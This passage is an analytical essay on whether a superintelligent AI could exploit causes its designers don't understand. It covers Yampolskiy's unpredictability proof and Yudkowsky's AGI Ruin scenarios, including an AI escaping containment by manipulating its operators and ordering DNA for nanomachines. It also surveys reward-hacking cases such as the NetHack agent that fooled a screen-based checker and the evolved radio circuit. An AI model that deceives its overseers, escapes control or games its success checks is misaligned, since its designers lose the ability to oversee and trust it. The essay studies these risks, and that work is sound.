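The last objection, of which Yampolskiy gathers several versions, is that much about a more intelligent agent remains predictable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects competing superintelligences to show some of the regularities of economic rationality, and thinks that knowing their values would tell us a good deal about the future they would create. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggests using the laws of physics to rule out some possibilities. Israeli and Goldenfeld showed that certain physical processes are predictable at a coarser scale even though their details can't be worked out without simulating every step. Arbital adds the example of someone who finds superconducting cables in an alien machine and could infer that they carry electricity efficiently, without knowing what the aliens wanted it for.

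General predictions like these are compatible with Vinge's Principle, which concerns exact actions, but they may lack the detail designers need. In an example adapted from the discussion of *Vingean Agency*, a car owner expects a mechanic to open the bonnet and pick up a wrench, but she still doesn't know which bolt to watch. Likewise, the club player may know that Deep Blue will attack her king and still have no defence. A general prediction is enough for designers only if one safeguard works against every plan that fits it.

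### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy presents the unpredictability of superintelligence as a theorem and proves it by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

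Yampolskiy's proof is the Deep Blue argument with "smarter than any person" in place of "better at chess", and this change weakens it. He assumes that making the same decisions is enough to be equally smart, however long they take. By that standard, someone who spent 720 years on each move would be Deep Blue's equal. He also leaves out the condition on the domain, which matters because a superintelligence can be smarter than us overall and still play tic-tac-toe no better than we do. The proof supports only the claim that a person working unaided cannot predict *all* of a superintelligence's decisions. The person may still predict many of them, and Yampolskiy agrees that statistical forecasts can do better than chance.

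He also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. RandomBlue is a counterexample, because it is hard to predict despite being much the weaker player. Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as a related result, which states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. The theorem applies to stupid programs as much as to clever ones, and it does not rule out proofs about particular programs.

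The proof does not address whether the person would recognise a good decision if someone showed it to her. In logical chess, a program can outplay every human with moves that nobody foresees, although the game has no hidden regularities to exploit. Superhuman skill and unpredictability therefore do not imply strong uncontainability, which is impossible in logical chess. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's definition of strong uncontainability, and some arguments for it, separately from the proof. Those arguments need further premises about how much of a domain people still do not understand, and about what happened in the past when one group knew far more than another.

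## Whether superhuman skill implies the use of unknown causes

A program can beat everyone at logical chess without using any cause its opponents don't know, because the game contains none. In the real world too, a planner might outdo human experts through faster calculation and wider search while every one of its plans passed the recognition test. It can use causes its designers don't know only if four further things are true.

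1. The domain contains a causal regularity that the designers do not know.
2. The agent can learn this regularity from data it has or can obtain.
3. The agent's actions can reach it.
4. Using it pays, in that it serves the agent's goal better than the plans the designers already understand.

The air conditioner meets all four conditions today, relative to the 10th-century householder. Compressed gas gets hot, experimenters have measured by how much, factories can make compressors, and people want more cooling than a stream provides. Gas behaved the same way in the 10th century, but nobody knew the rule or could have built the machine.

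Strong uncontainability can be likely even when any given regularity is unlikely to meet all four conditions, because the agent needs only one that does. Designers can rule it out only if every regularity they don't know fails at least one condition. Suppose a domain contains 1,000 unknown regularities, and each has an independent one-in-ten chance of meeting each of the last three conditions. Any given regularity has a one-in-1,000 chance of being usable, but the chance that at least one is usable is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 100 unknown regularities, it is about 10%. These figures are invented, and the independence assumption is doubtful because one circumstance can rule out many regularities together. For example, an agent locked in a bare room with no tools fails the third condition for almost every regularity, however many there are.

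### Whether anything is left to find

How much people know varies greatly between domains. Chemists can say with confidence that no chemical reagent will turn lead into gold, even if an arbitrarily intelligent agent chooses the reagent. A chemical reaction rearranges the outer electrons of atoms and involves a few electronvolts of energy per atom. Turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from the nucleus, which takes millions of electronvolts. This limit applies even to reagents that nobody has ever made, but it rules out only chemical methods. Physicists have made minute amounts of gold from lead in a particle accelerator, and an agent that wanted gold could also sell the lead and buy some.

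The main opposing argument is an induction from history. People in the 10th century could not have predicted the limits of what people in the 20th would do, although both had the same kind of brain. Many generations in between could have supposed they knew all the important laws, and would have been wrong. Yudkowsky asks why the present generation should be the first to be right.

This is good evidence for the first condition, but much weaker evidence that intelligence will supply the second. A thousand years of instruments, records and experiments separated the two centuries, while the brains were the same, a point central to the argument. The example therefore shows what a gap in knowledge can do. Applying it to an AI system requires the further assumption that greater intelligence would quickly create such a gap.

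Physicists today have equations that describe the atoms and light of everyday life extremely well, which nobody had in the 10th century. Someone might conclude that only exotic surprises remain, and that an agent could not use them.

But people often can't solve the equations. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom have 28 electrons between them. A physicist writing down the electrons' exact joint state on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions, would need 1,000 numbers for one electron, a million for two, and 10^84 for all 28, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists instead use approximations, which miss things.

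This raises a difficulty for the recognition test, which allows the designers time to think. If they know the equations, every effect in chemistry arguably follows from what they know. But if no computer could ever finish the calculation, it makes more sense to count the regularity as unknown than as an unfinished calculation, since those were treated separately because more time would fix them. On this reading, a complete theory of fundamental physics would still leave plenty to discover in medicine, materials and minds.

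Some people look for a limit on what could still be discovered in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large and old universe. If physics allowed travel faster than light to places nobody had visited before, civilisations from a much larger region could have reached Earth, and their absence would be harder to explain. This is only weak evidence against such travel, because civilisations may be so rare that we would expect to see none either way. The paradox also provides no evidence about discoveries whose effects would not be visible from other stars, such as a new way to influence people.

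### Four items from *AGI Ruin*

*AGI Ruin* contains the best-known case for expecting unknown causes, in items 28, 29, 30 and 36. These items don't all concern the same kind of uncontainability.

Item 28 concerns weak cognitive uncontainability. Yudkowsky argues that if an AI is smarter than people in the domain where it operates, they cannot mentally check all the possibilities it examines, because it "searches parts of the option space we don't". This can be true even if the AI relies only on laws that people already know.

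In item 29, he argues that an AI's outputs pass through the real world, a huge domain that people only partly know, before they have their effects. People therefore can't tell from an output whether its consequences will be good. This involves unknown regularities, but the AI need not know about them either. The French doctors in Panama did not know they were causing harm when they bred mosquitoes in bowls of water. Accidental harm requires only that the regularity exists and that someone's actions trigger it. The second and fourth conditions matter only when an agent uses the regularity on purpose.

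Item 30 is about a "pivotal act", one large enough to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Yudkowsky holds that if people can't already perform such an act, it will depend on the AI working out things they don't know. At minimum, he says, the AI would know that a certain sequence of actions gets the wanted result. That supports only weak uncontainability, but the rest of the item assumes something stronger.

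Yudkowsky concludes that people would not be competent to work out all the results of the AI's plan. "All" is a demanding standard, since engineers don't work out all the results of building a bridge. The designers who had never thought of a wind tower could still confirm that it cools a house by 8 degrees. Mathematicians regularly check proofs they could not have found, although a proof isn't the sort of act he has in mind.

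Item 36 is about the strong kind. Yudkowsky repeats the air conditioner example and then applies it to the human mind, which he considers both very complicated and poorly understood. He mentions optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis, mania and afterimages. For example, someone who had never experienced an afterimage would have little reason to believe that staring at a red square would make a white wall look green. Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to defeat people by methods of this kind, which would seem like magic even to someone who had seen the strategy. He infers that keeping an AI in a sealed computer can work only if the AI is relatively weak, because its operators "are not secure systems".

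Human psychology is probably the strongest candidate for a domain that meets the four conditions. It almost certainly contains regularities that nobody has described. An AI could use them by talking to people, and one that wanted to escape would gain a lot by influencing its operators. It could also learn them from the enormous written record of how people behave. But most of the effects on Yudkowsky's list, such as afterimages, give an outsider little control over what a person does next. And superhuman persuasion might consist of choosing familiar methods very well. An AI could defeat its operators with flattery, bribes or a convincing lie, all of which they would recognise if they heard the plan described.

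The same is true of the most famous scenario in *AGI Ruin*, where an AI emails DNA sequences to a commercial laboratory and persuades someone to mix the proteins that come back, which then assemble into tiny machines. Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, and he believes existing analysis already shows that such machines are physically possible. If the analysis does show this, the plan relies on physics that specialists know. His case for danger therefore does not depend on strong uncontainability, although that would make the danger harder to guard against.

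### How much an agent could learn from a little data

Much of the disagreement is about the second condition. In *That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Earth has an average IQ of 140, and one day the stars begin to change in brightness, one per second. The changes form a message of 4,194,304 bits, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. Similar messages follow every ten years. People work out that the messages are frames of a film from a universe with different physics, and infer much of that physics before the senders have finished teaching them the word for "rock". They eventually trick the senders into giving them access to the aliens' computer network, and build machines in the aliens' world. This takes half a billion years on Earth and three days for the aliens.

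Humanity plays the part of the AI in this story. The moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his evidence efficiently. Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would have come up with general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple, and might guess it from the first frame if it also saw a bent blade of grass.

Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from data. On average, one bit can at most halve the probability spread over the remaining hypotheses. But 4,194,304 bits could in principle pick out one hypothesis from 2^4,194,304 equally likely ones, a number with more than a million digits. He compares this limit to the power of a supernova, which is also finite but far more than a fireproof suit can withstand.

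A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in 2023 that the amount of data matters less than its relevance to the question. Newton's theory holds that masses attract one another, but two 100-gram apples half a metre apart pull on each other with a force of only two or three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. A film of the two apples falling side by side shows no sign of this attraction, so for a viewer who has never heard of the Earth, it is evidence *against* Newton's theory. Measuring the attraction between objects in a laboratory took a deliberate experiment, for which Henry Cavendish needed a 160-kilogram ball, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts.

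The film also fits many other theories. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on all objects equally. To prefer Newton, the viewer must believe in an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than the apple. Later frames add little, because once the viewer has inferred a constant acceleration from 20 frames, the 21st only confirms it. General relativity is even harder to infer. The evidence that favoured it over Newton included a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit of about a hundredth of a degree per century, which astronomers found through long and very precise observation. At the end, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of the apple and grass were computer graphics, made by programs that contained neither theory of gravity.

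Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity but might still rank Newton's theory above it. titotal takes him to mean that it would give Newton a high probability and Einstein a fairly high one. Defenders of Yudkowsky's original claim add that a mathematically gifted mind might find Einstein's equations simple enough to consider early, and that a real photograph, unlike a computer image, contains traces of how light and matter behave.

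Yudkowsky and titotal agree that a bit carries no information about something with which it is completely uncorrelated. They disagree about how much use anyone could make of a very faint correlation. The ideal reasoner in Yudkowsky's argument has infinite computing power and simulates every simple universe to see which ones would produce the message. No physical machine can do that, and a real one would have to separate the effect of the apples' attraction from that of the wind without knowing what wind is, so titotal has the stronger argument about the apple.

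This matters less than it seems, though, because no actual AI system would have to start from three frames, as titotal grants. A system that can read has centuries of experimental results and doesn't need to rediscover gravity. To use an unknown cause, it would have to find something in those results that nobody has noticed, or obtain new results.

The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930* (2026) describes a possible test of the first route. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on text up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The developers of talkie, a language model with a cutoff of 1930, hope that larger such models will show whether an AI can anticipate later discoveries. Success in the 1911 test would be impressive, but Einstein derived the theory from roughly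 the same data, so it wouldn't show how often existing data are enough.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor support the second half of titotal's case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people gain much of their knowledge only by trying things in the real world, at a pace that faster thinking cannot greatly increase. They also doubt that human limits are as severe in other areas as in chess. Much of the error in forecasting elections or persuading people to act against their own interests comes from randomness that nobody can remove, and Narayanan and Kapoor think trained people already perform close to the best possible level.

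One reply to the last point is that an outcome may look random because the observer is missing a regularity. An outbreak of yellow fever must have looked unpredictable to doctors who knew nothing about mosquitoes. So a claim that the remaining error is irreducible assumes that no unknown regularity would reduce it, which is what is in dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about experiments is harder to answer. An AI can run experiments, or ask people to run them, but thinking can't speed up the processes being studied, such as aging in mice.

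*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) explains why the pace should vary between fields. In mathematics and programming, a system can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, so it can generate and score huge numbers of them, whereas a biomedical test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) warns that AI already generates hypotheses much faster than scientists can verify them. An agent that has to experiment is therefore slower, and its designers have a better chance of noticing what it is doing, but neither of these makes strong uncontainability impossible.

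An agent can exploit a regularity without understanding it, since trial and error is enough if the agent can easily run many trials. Brewers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew that it was alive. Evolutionary search programs, which use no theory, have built circuits that exploit physical effects their designers had not considered.

### Reaching the cause and gaining from it

The third condition can be easier to meet than it looks because an agent can act through other people. An AI that only produces text can still order a product or give instructions to someone who trusts it, so a designer who wants to know what the system can reach has to consider everything its readers might do. Some regularities remain out of reach, however. For example, a system might know exactly how to use the conditions inside a star but have no access to one.

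The fourth condition gets less attention. Suppose an agent wants to cool a house and suspects, without having tested it, that a compressor would cool it by 15 degrees. If the agent is wrong, the compressor will do nothing. A wind tower will certainly cool the house by 8 degrees. The compressor's expected cooling is 15 degrees times the probability that it works, so the agent should prefer the wind tower unless it is more than 8/15, or about 53%, sure of the compressor. A planner that can't test such an idea first may sensibly ignore a real regularity and choose something the designers would have recognised.

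An agent may also do so well by familiar means that it has no reason to look for others. A program that always wins at chess by making good moves gains nothing by discovering a weakness in its opponent's visual system. This changes if designers remove the familiar means. If they ban the wind tower as well as the stream, the untested compressor becomes the best option left, even with a 20% chance of working.

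### Two bounds from nuclear weapons research

Historical cases help show how reliably experts can rule things out. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb, tested in 1954, expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15. The bomb contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7, and the designers thought the lithium-7 would be inert. Instead it turned into tritium, a form of hydrogen that takes part in fusion, far faster than they expected. The extra 9 megatons equaled the yield of about 600 Hiroshima bombs, and the fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

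These were outstanding scientists working in their own field, with every reason to be careful. Better arithmetic would still have given them 6 megatons, because their calculation omitted a reaction. Their forecast depended on knowing how each ingredient behaved, including the lithium-7 they thought they could ignore. Measuring how lithium-7 responds to fast neutrons might have prevented the error.

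In 1946, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller studied whether a nuclear bomb might set off a runaway fusion reaction in the nitrogen of the air. They compared the energy the reactions would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the losses were greater at any temperature. A reaction therefore could not sustain itself, whatever had started it. They reached this conclusion without trying to forecast an explosion in detail.

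This kind of argument is more robust than the Bravo forecast. It only has to show that one total is larger than another, so it can tolerate considerable errors in both. But the physicists still had to count every important source of energy. An unknown reaction that released far more heat would have invalidated their argument, much as lithium-7 invalidated the Bravo forecast eight years later. The three physicists knew this and recommended further work because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

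Nielsen is glad that the mistake concerned lithium and that the nitrogen calculation was right. However, these two cases don't show that such calculations fail half the time. People remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong and forget the many tests whose yields were close to the forecast. The atmospheric study has the opposite bias, since nobody would have survived to record a failure.

The cases also do not show that a clever agent could have discovered the lithium reaction before the test from the data then available. But nobody was trying to exploit the designers' error, whereas a planner that would gain from such an error might search for it. The record of honest experts surprised by nature may therefore overstate or understate how well expert bounds would hold up against an intelligent opponent.

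### What AI had discovered in nature by late 2026

AI systems now find natural regularities that specialists had missed. According to Zitnik, scientists have confirmed several AI-generated findings in the laboratory. In one case from September 2026, for which detailed figures are available, agents running Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 discovered an enzyme system that nobody had described before, in the genes of bacteriophages (viruses that attack bacteria). *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how they found it.

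Anthropic's biologists asked the agents to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, over 949 sessions. They recovered about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins, and wrote 19 reports for people to review. The discovery came from a side path, when one agent was reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme and wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats and checked whether anyone had already described something similar before reporting the pattern to the biologists.

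The system consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 copies of a short DNA sequence. The row resembles the arrays in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes, but lacks the genes that normally accompany such arrays. Laboratory tests showed that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs. In published data from one virus, these made up as much as 8% of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. Anthropic's team has not yet shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on these RNAs.

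Bassi (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, reports that nobody knows what the enzyme system does or whether it will be useful, but considers the work a major advance because the AI did most of it alone. The discovery has also caused controversy (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*), and some biologists called the work routine.

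Whether or not the discovery was routine, the specialists had not known of the system, so the first condition holds. The second holds in part. The agents found the pattern in data that people had already collected, which supports Yudkowsky's view that such data contain more than their owners have noticed. But they could not learn the system's function from the database, which supports titotal's position. Knowing that certain repeats lie beside a certain gene also doesn't establish what causes what. The third and fourth conditions don't yet arise, because nobody can plan around an enzyme whose effects are unknown.

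The case is therefore good evidence that AI can get ahead of specialists' knowledge of nature, but only indirect evidence for strong uncontainability. It would be much closer to an example of strong uncontainability if an agent had access to a laboratory and learned the enzyme's function before the agent's designers did.

### Ideas that people might never understand

In the examples so far, people could learn what they were missing. Someone could teach the householder about gases, and biologists may work out what the new enzyme does. A more extreme possibility is that humans can never understand some useful ideas, just as the chimpanzee can't understand the air conditioner. The philosopher Colin McGinn calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if the mind's ways of forming concepts can never allow it to grasp that theory.

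One argument against closure is that a person with enough paper and time could follow the rules of any computer program, including one that simulated a mind that did understand the idea. Chimpanzees can't do this, which suggests that humans have crossed a threshold that chimpanzees haven't. But a person could follow the steps without understanding the idea, just as a clerk could carry out Deep Blue's calculations by hand for centuries without learning why the move was good.

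A plan might also be beyond human understanding because its explanation is too long. If the shortest explanation of why a plan works ran to a billion pages, nobody could take in the whole, even if each page were clear. Whether nature contains useful regularities that can't be explained more briefly is an open question. People have often replaced long explanations with short ones after finding the right concept, so not having found a short explanation yet is weak evidence that none exists.

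Malone (2026), in *AI's black box problem*, asks what happens if AI produces answers in physics that people can't, or don't, understand. Both cases are equally bad for designers who have to approve a plan today, because they would not expect the plan to work in either. But if they just don't understand the idea yet, they can ask for an explanation and test it piece by piece. If they can't understand it, no explanation will help, and they can only observe what the plan does on a small scale and decide whether to trust it on a larger one.

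## Case reports from search and learning systems

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 stories from across machine learning that researchers tell each other about programs solving problems in ways nobody intended. The researchers involved supplied new accounts or details for 16 of them. The paper is a sequel to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), which covered programs that imitate natural selection. The newer cases range from AlphaGo's Move 37, in a game with known rules, to circuits on a laboratory bench. Some reports are detailed enough to apply the recognition test, which is whether the designers would have expected the plan to work if they had been given only an exact description of it.

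### Circuits that used their surroundings

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, set out to make a chip distinguish a 1 kilohertz tone from a 10 kilohertz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. The chip was a grid of small logic cells that a computer can rewire, and Thompson used 100 of them. Many people thought the task was impossible, because even the shorter tone cycle lasted more than 20,000 times as long as a cell takes to respond, and Thompson provided no clock or other timing component.

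A genetic algorithm searched for the design, starting from 50 random settings of the 1,800 bits that control the cells. It loaded each setting onto the real chip and scored how much the average output differed between the two tones. It then made the next generation by keeping the best setting and by combining and randomly altering others, favoring those with high scores. None of the first 50 circuits could do the task at all, but after about 4,100 generations the best circuit did it without visible errors.

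Thompson had a program freeze cells at constant values and check whether performance suffered, to find out which cells mattered. Only 32 were needed, and some of these had no connected path to the output. Freezing one of them badly degraded the circuit even though no other cell received its result. Thompson suspected that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. The chip's makers intended every cell to switch cleanly between 0 and 1. The evolved circuit probably also used the voltages in between, and it certainly used some influence that a logic diagram leaves out.

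Suppose Thompson had shown the final settings to a digital engineer before anyone ran them. The engineer would have no reason to expect a working circuit, and she would wrongly predict that deleting the unconnected cells would have no effect. She knows that transistors are physical objects and that nearby wires can influence each other. But to predict the circuit's behaviour from that knowledge, she would have to solve equations for every piece of metal, oxide and silicon involved, which Thompson considered impractical. If regularities that follow only from an impractical calculation count as unknown, this is a case of strong uncontainability. It is a modest case because the missing knowledge concerns only how neighbouring cells on this chip affect each other and involves no new law of physics.

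Bird and Layzell (2002) describe a stranger result in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*. They used a board with 10 transistors whose connections a computer could switch, and wanted an oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady rhythm, at 25 kilohertz. Engineers normally set the rhythm with a capacitor, which stores and releases charge, but this board had none. Random networks of transistors almost never oscillate, so Layzell also rewarded any strong output, including noise, to give the search somewhere to start.

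Some circuits then scored well without oscillating steadily. They seem to have picked up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplified them. The board's metal tracks served as an aerial, and the very high resistance of an open switch made the input sensitive enough to detect such faint signals. The output of many of these circuits rose when someone held a hand nearby. The radio signal looked stable during scoring because each test covered only two milliseconds of output.

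An electronics engineer who heard this plan described would see how it could earn a high score. She might miss it if she saw only the switch settings, but she would be lacking only some calculation and the ordinary fact that computers in the room were giving off a suitable signal. The evolved radio is therefore closer to weak uncontainability, even though nobody had thought of it.

Two less famous results from the same experiments better distinguish strong from weak uncontainability. Some earlier circuits worked only while Layzell's oscilloscope was plugged in, because current flowed through it to ground. A simulated circuit worked with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope. The engineers' model predicted the circuit's behavior correctly once it included the whole plan, as weak uncontainability requires.

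Ten of the 20 runs did produce real oscillators, within 1% of the target frequency. Bird and Layzell report that these circuits failed to oscillate in simulation, even with all the stray capacitance they expected the hardware to contain. This is close to a direct application of the recognition test, because the experts gave their model a description of the plan, the model predicted failure, and the plan worked. It does not quite establish strong uncontainability, because the model may have lacked accurate measurements of the parts rather than a causal regularity. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and the experimenters could not probe the inside of the switches at all.

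### Rules that a person wrote and rules that a network learned

A program in a simulation can use only what the simulation's rules allow, so if the designers know those rules, its surprises should be of the weak kind. The physicist Mario Krenn's program Melvin is a good test of this. *Automated Search for new Quantum Experiments* (2015) describes how Melvin looks for new experiments by assembling virtual ones from standard optical parts and calculating what each would produce. It also adds useful groups of parts to its toolbox. Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger (2020) calculate in *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* that an experiment with 15 parts and 120 choices for each has about 10^31 possible arrangements, which is too many for anyone to list.

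Krenn wanted complex forms of entanglement, in which the properties of several photons are linked. A pair of photons has three-dimensional entanglement if, for example, both may turn out red, both green or both blue. In March 2014, he gave the program two crystals that could each produce such a pair. Three possibilities for each pair make nine combinations, and he assumed that no state could exceed nine dimensions. When he came back a week later, the program had found a state with ten dimensions.

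Krenn had expected each crystal to produce one pair of photons. In the arrangement Melvin found, a single crystal produces all four, and quantum mechanics leaves open which of the two crystals it is. The photons' paths overlap so that they carry no trace of their origin. The choice of crystal therefore becomes another property that can be entangled, and the multiplication that gave nine no longer applies.

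Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that he needed a few days of discussion with his supervisor, Anton Zeilinger, to understand this. They realised that the program had rediscovered a technique from a famous experiment of the early 1990s. Krenn had not known about the technique, and nobody had applied it to entanglement. Once they understood it, they could extend it to many other cases by hand. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016) presents the general method and credits the computer's output for it. *Automated discovery of high-dimensional multipartite entanglement with photons that never interacted* (Arlt, Krenn and Gu, 2025) uses the method in further designs, all of which software found.

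This is a case of weak uncontainability, although Krenn recalls that the result "should have been completely impossible". He had written the rule for every optical part himself, and the program calculated ten from those rules. With the diagram and enough time, he could have done the same calculation. His limit of nine was a shortcut that contradicted his own model. The case also shows that being able to check a plan in principle can offer little protection in practice. For a few days, two specialists could not explain a plan that their own theory supported, and a reviewer with only an hour might have rejected it as a mistake.

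Some simulators, however, run on rules that no person wrote. *AI Finds A Way* includes an experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained a neural network to imitate the video game Doom, then trained an agent to play inside the imitation. The agent learned to move so that the monsters never fired and fireballs that had begun to form went out. Nothing like this happens in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber knew how Doom works but not the rules the network had learned, which nobody had written down, so a description of the agent's movements would have given them no reason to expect fewer fireballs.

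Within the neural network's imitation of the game, this is a case of strong uncontainability. Ha and Schmidhuber could have discovered the trick by running the movements through the network, but the recognition test does not allow trying the plan out. Krenn's calculation is different because it starts from rules he already knew. The experimenters noticed the fireball trick easily because it was useless in the real game. The case matters because developers increasingly train agents in simulators that are themselves neural networks, and even such purely digital domains can contain regularities that their makers do not know.

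### Plans the experts could have listed

In most of the other cases, the designers knew enough to recognise the plan but had not thought of it. One example comes from a tokamak, a ring-shaped fusion reactor that confines hot plasma with magnetic coils. Physicists at the Swiss Plasma Center had spent years perfecting their controllers, and many doubted that a neural network could do the same job. An early version of the network kept the plasma stable for two seconds by using coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine.

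Martin Riedmiller, who helped lead the project, says the physicists were "very surprised that this worked at all", so they might have doubted the plan if someone had described it to them. But the network had learned in a simulator based on established plasma physics, so the physicists' own model implied that the coils could do the job. The physicists also knew at once that the strain was a problem. A human engineer would have ruled these coils out because of it, so nobody had thought to forbid them. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, and the team removed the coils from the network's control and retrained it successfully.

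The NetHack case is stranger but easier to classify. NetHack is a video game about exploring a dungeon full of monsters. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) gave an agent the task of finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. They rewarded it for reaching the Oracle and for events that a language model rated as signs of good play. The agent succeeded far more often than earlier agents, but it almost never left the first level.

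The agent instead survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate it, after which other monsters appeared on the screen in changing disguises. It then had to approach a monster without attacking, survive the encounter, and wait for the monster to look like the Oracle. The program that checked for success used only what appeared on the screen, so it counted this as finding the Oracle. Dharna and colleagues give the success rate as 40%, but the figure in the original paper is about 30%.

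Anyone who knew what the mold did and how the checker worked would have expected this plan to succeed. Both facts were in the code, so the uncontainability is weak. The case also shows how greater skill can produce unlisted plans. An agent trained only on the reward for reaching the Oracle never found the trick, probably because it could not survive long enough. The second reward taught the agent to survive, which let it reach a flaw that had been in the checker all along.

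Many other entries in the collection are similar. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared, scoring about 20% more than human players. Agents in a StarCraft battle learned to leave the area where they had control, because the game's own competent software then took over the fight. Anyone who heard either plan and knew the scoring would see why it worked.

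### What a search can exploit without knowing any physics

Thompson's genetic algorithm contained no theory of electricity. It changed bits, loaded them onto a chip and compared scores. After about 250,000 trials of roughly five seconds each, run over two to three weeks on an ordinary desktop computer, it produced a circuit that relied on effects the digital model of the chip does not include. A system therefore does not need great intelligence to exploit causes its designers have not modelled.

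In 1958, the cybernetician Gordon Pask got a comparable result from an even simpler system. He placed electrodes in a dish of iron sulphate solution, where threads of iron grew along the paths that carried the most current. He rewarded useful behaviour by supplying more current, which let the threads grow further. In about half a day, the dish could distinguish a 50-hertz tone from a 100-hertz one. Pask had not designed a sound sensor or specified its form.

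Bird and Layzell argue that such results require a physical system whose parts have no fixed role and respond to many kinds of influence. A simulation fails the physical requirement because its author has to decide in advance which influences exist, so a simulated board without radio waves can never evolve a radio. Engineers who test a system only in simulation may therefore leave out exactly the effects that would surprise them later.

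The three requirements do not include intelligence, but they help explain why such surprises are more common in loosely constrained hardware than in ordinary electronics, where engineers deliberately restrict what each part can do. These restrictions leave some of silicon's abilities unused but make conventional chips predictable. Thompson presents this trade-off as an opportunity because an unrestricted search can get more out of the same material, but the lost predictability is a drawback for anyone who has to vouch for the result.

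### Does the agent have to know the regularity?

The published definitions differ in what they require of the agent. Yudkowsky's short definition requires the agent to know facts that the observers lack. A genetic algorithm knows nothing in the ordinary sense, and Thompson put the word in quotation marks when he remarked that evolution does not "know" what the chip's designers intended. The longer definition in *strong uncontainability* requires an agent that can conceive of strategies that work through causes the observers cannot model. This also suggests that the agent understands something, although the test that follows concerns only the observers. Arbital's survey of advanced agents mentions only the observers' ignorance of the rules.

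It makes sense to require only that the agent's plan uses the regularity, whether or not the agent understands it. Suppose an engineer certifies that certain cells cannot affect the output because no wire connects them. She would be wrong about Thompson's circuit, and just as wrong if a physicist had designed it deliberately. Experimenters can also often find out what a trained network's behaviour depends on by freezing or removing parts, whereas it can be hard to tell what knowledge it contains.

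But use alone would be too broad a criterion, because nearly every plan relies on some cause that nobody involved understands. Brewers used yeast without understanding it, yet their customers expected beer because they had seen the method work. A plan belongs to the strong kind only if the designers' ignorance of the cause would also stop them from expecting the plan to work. With that condition, the definition doesn't need to include the agent's knowledge.

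Whether a searcher understands the cause it exploits still makes a large difference to the danger. The genetic algorithm had to test circuits a quarter of a million times, on equipment that Thompson could inspect at any moment. An agent that understood the coupling between cells could design a working circuit on the first attempt. Blind search is therefore a poor way to exploit an unknown cause when there is only one chance, or when early failures would alert someone.

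An agent that understands why its plan works should also find it easier to adapt the plan to new conditions. Thompson's circuit worked perfectly within the range of about 10°C to which the population had been exposed during the search, but made errors when he heated the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows. When he moved the circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. One of Bird and Layzell's oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby bench. An agent that understood why these circuits worked could have allowed for such changes.

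More trials can partly substitute for this understanding. Thompson's final population already contained a different circuit that was within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, and another 100 generations restored perfect performance. An experimenter could test whether an agent knows a regularity or merely uses it by changing the conditions and seeing whether the agent adjusts before it gets new feedback.

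### What selected cases can show

These reports prove that such plans exist but cannot show how common the plans are. Dharna and colleagues asked for stories in which AI "acted in a way that surprised its creators", especially if the behaviour could seem unsafe. They approached some researchers directly because they had heard those researchers had a good story. They did not ask anyone for runs in which the program behaved as expected, and there is no count of such runs.

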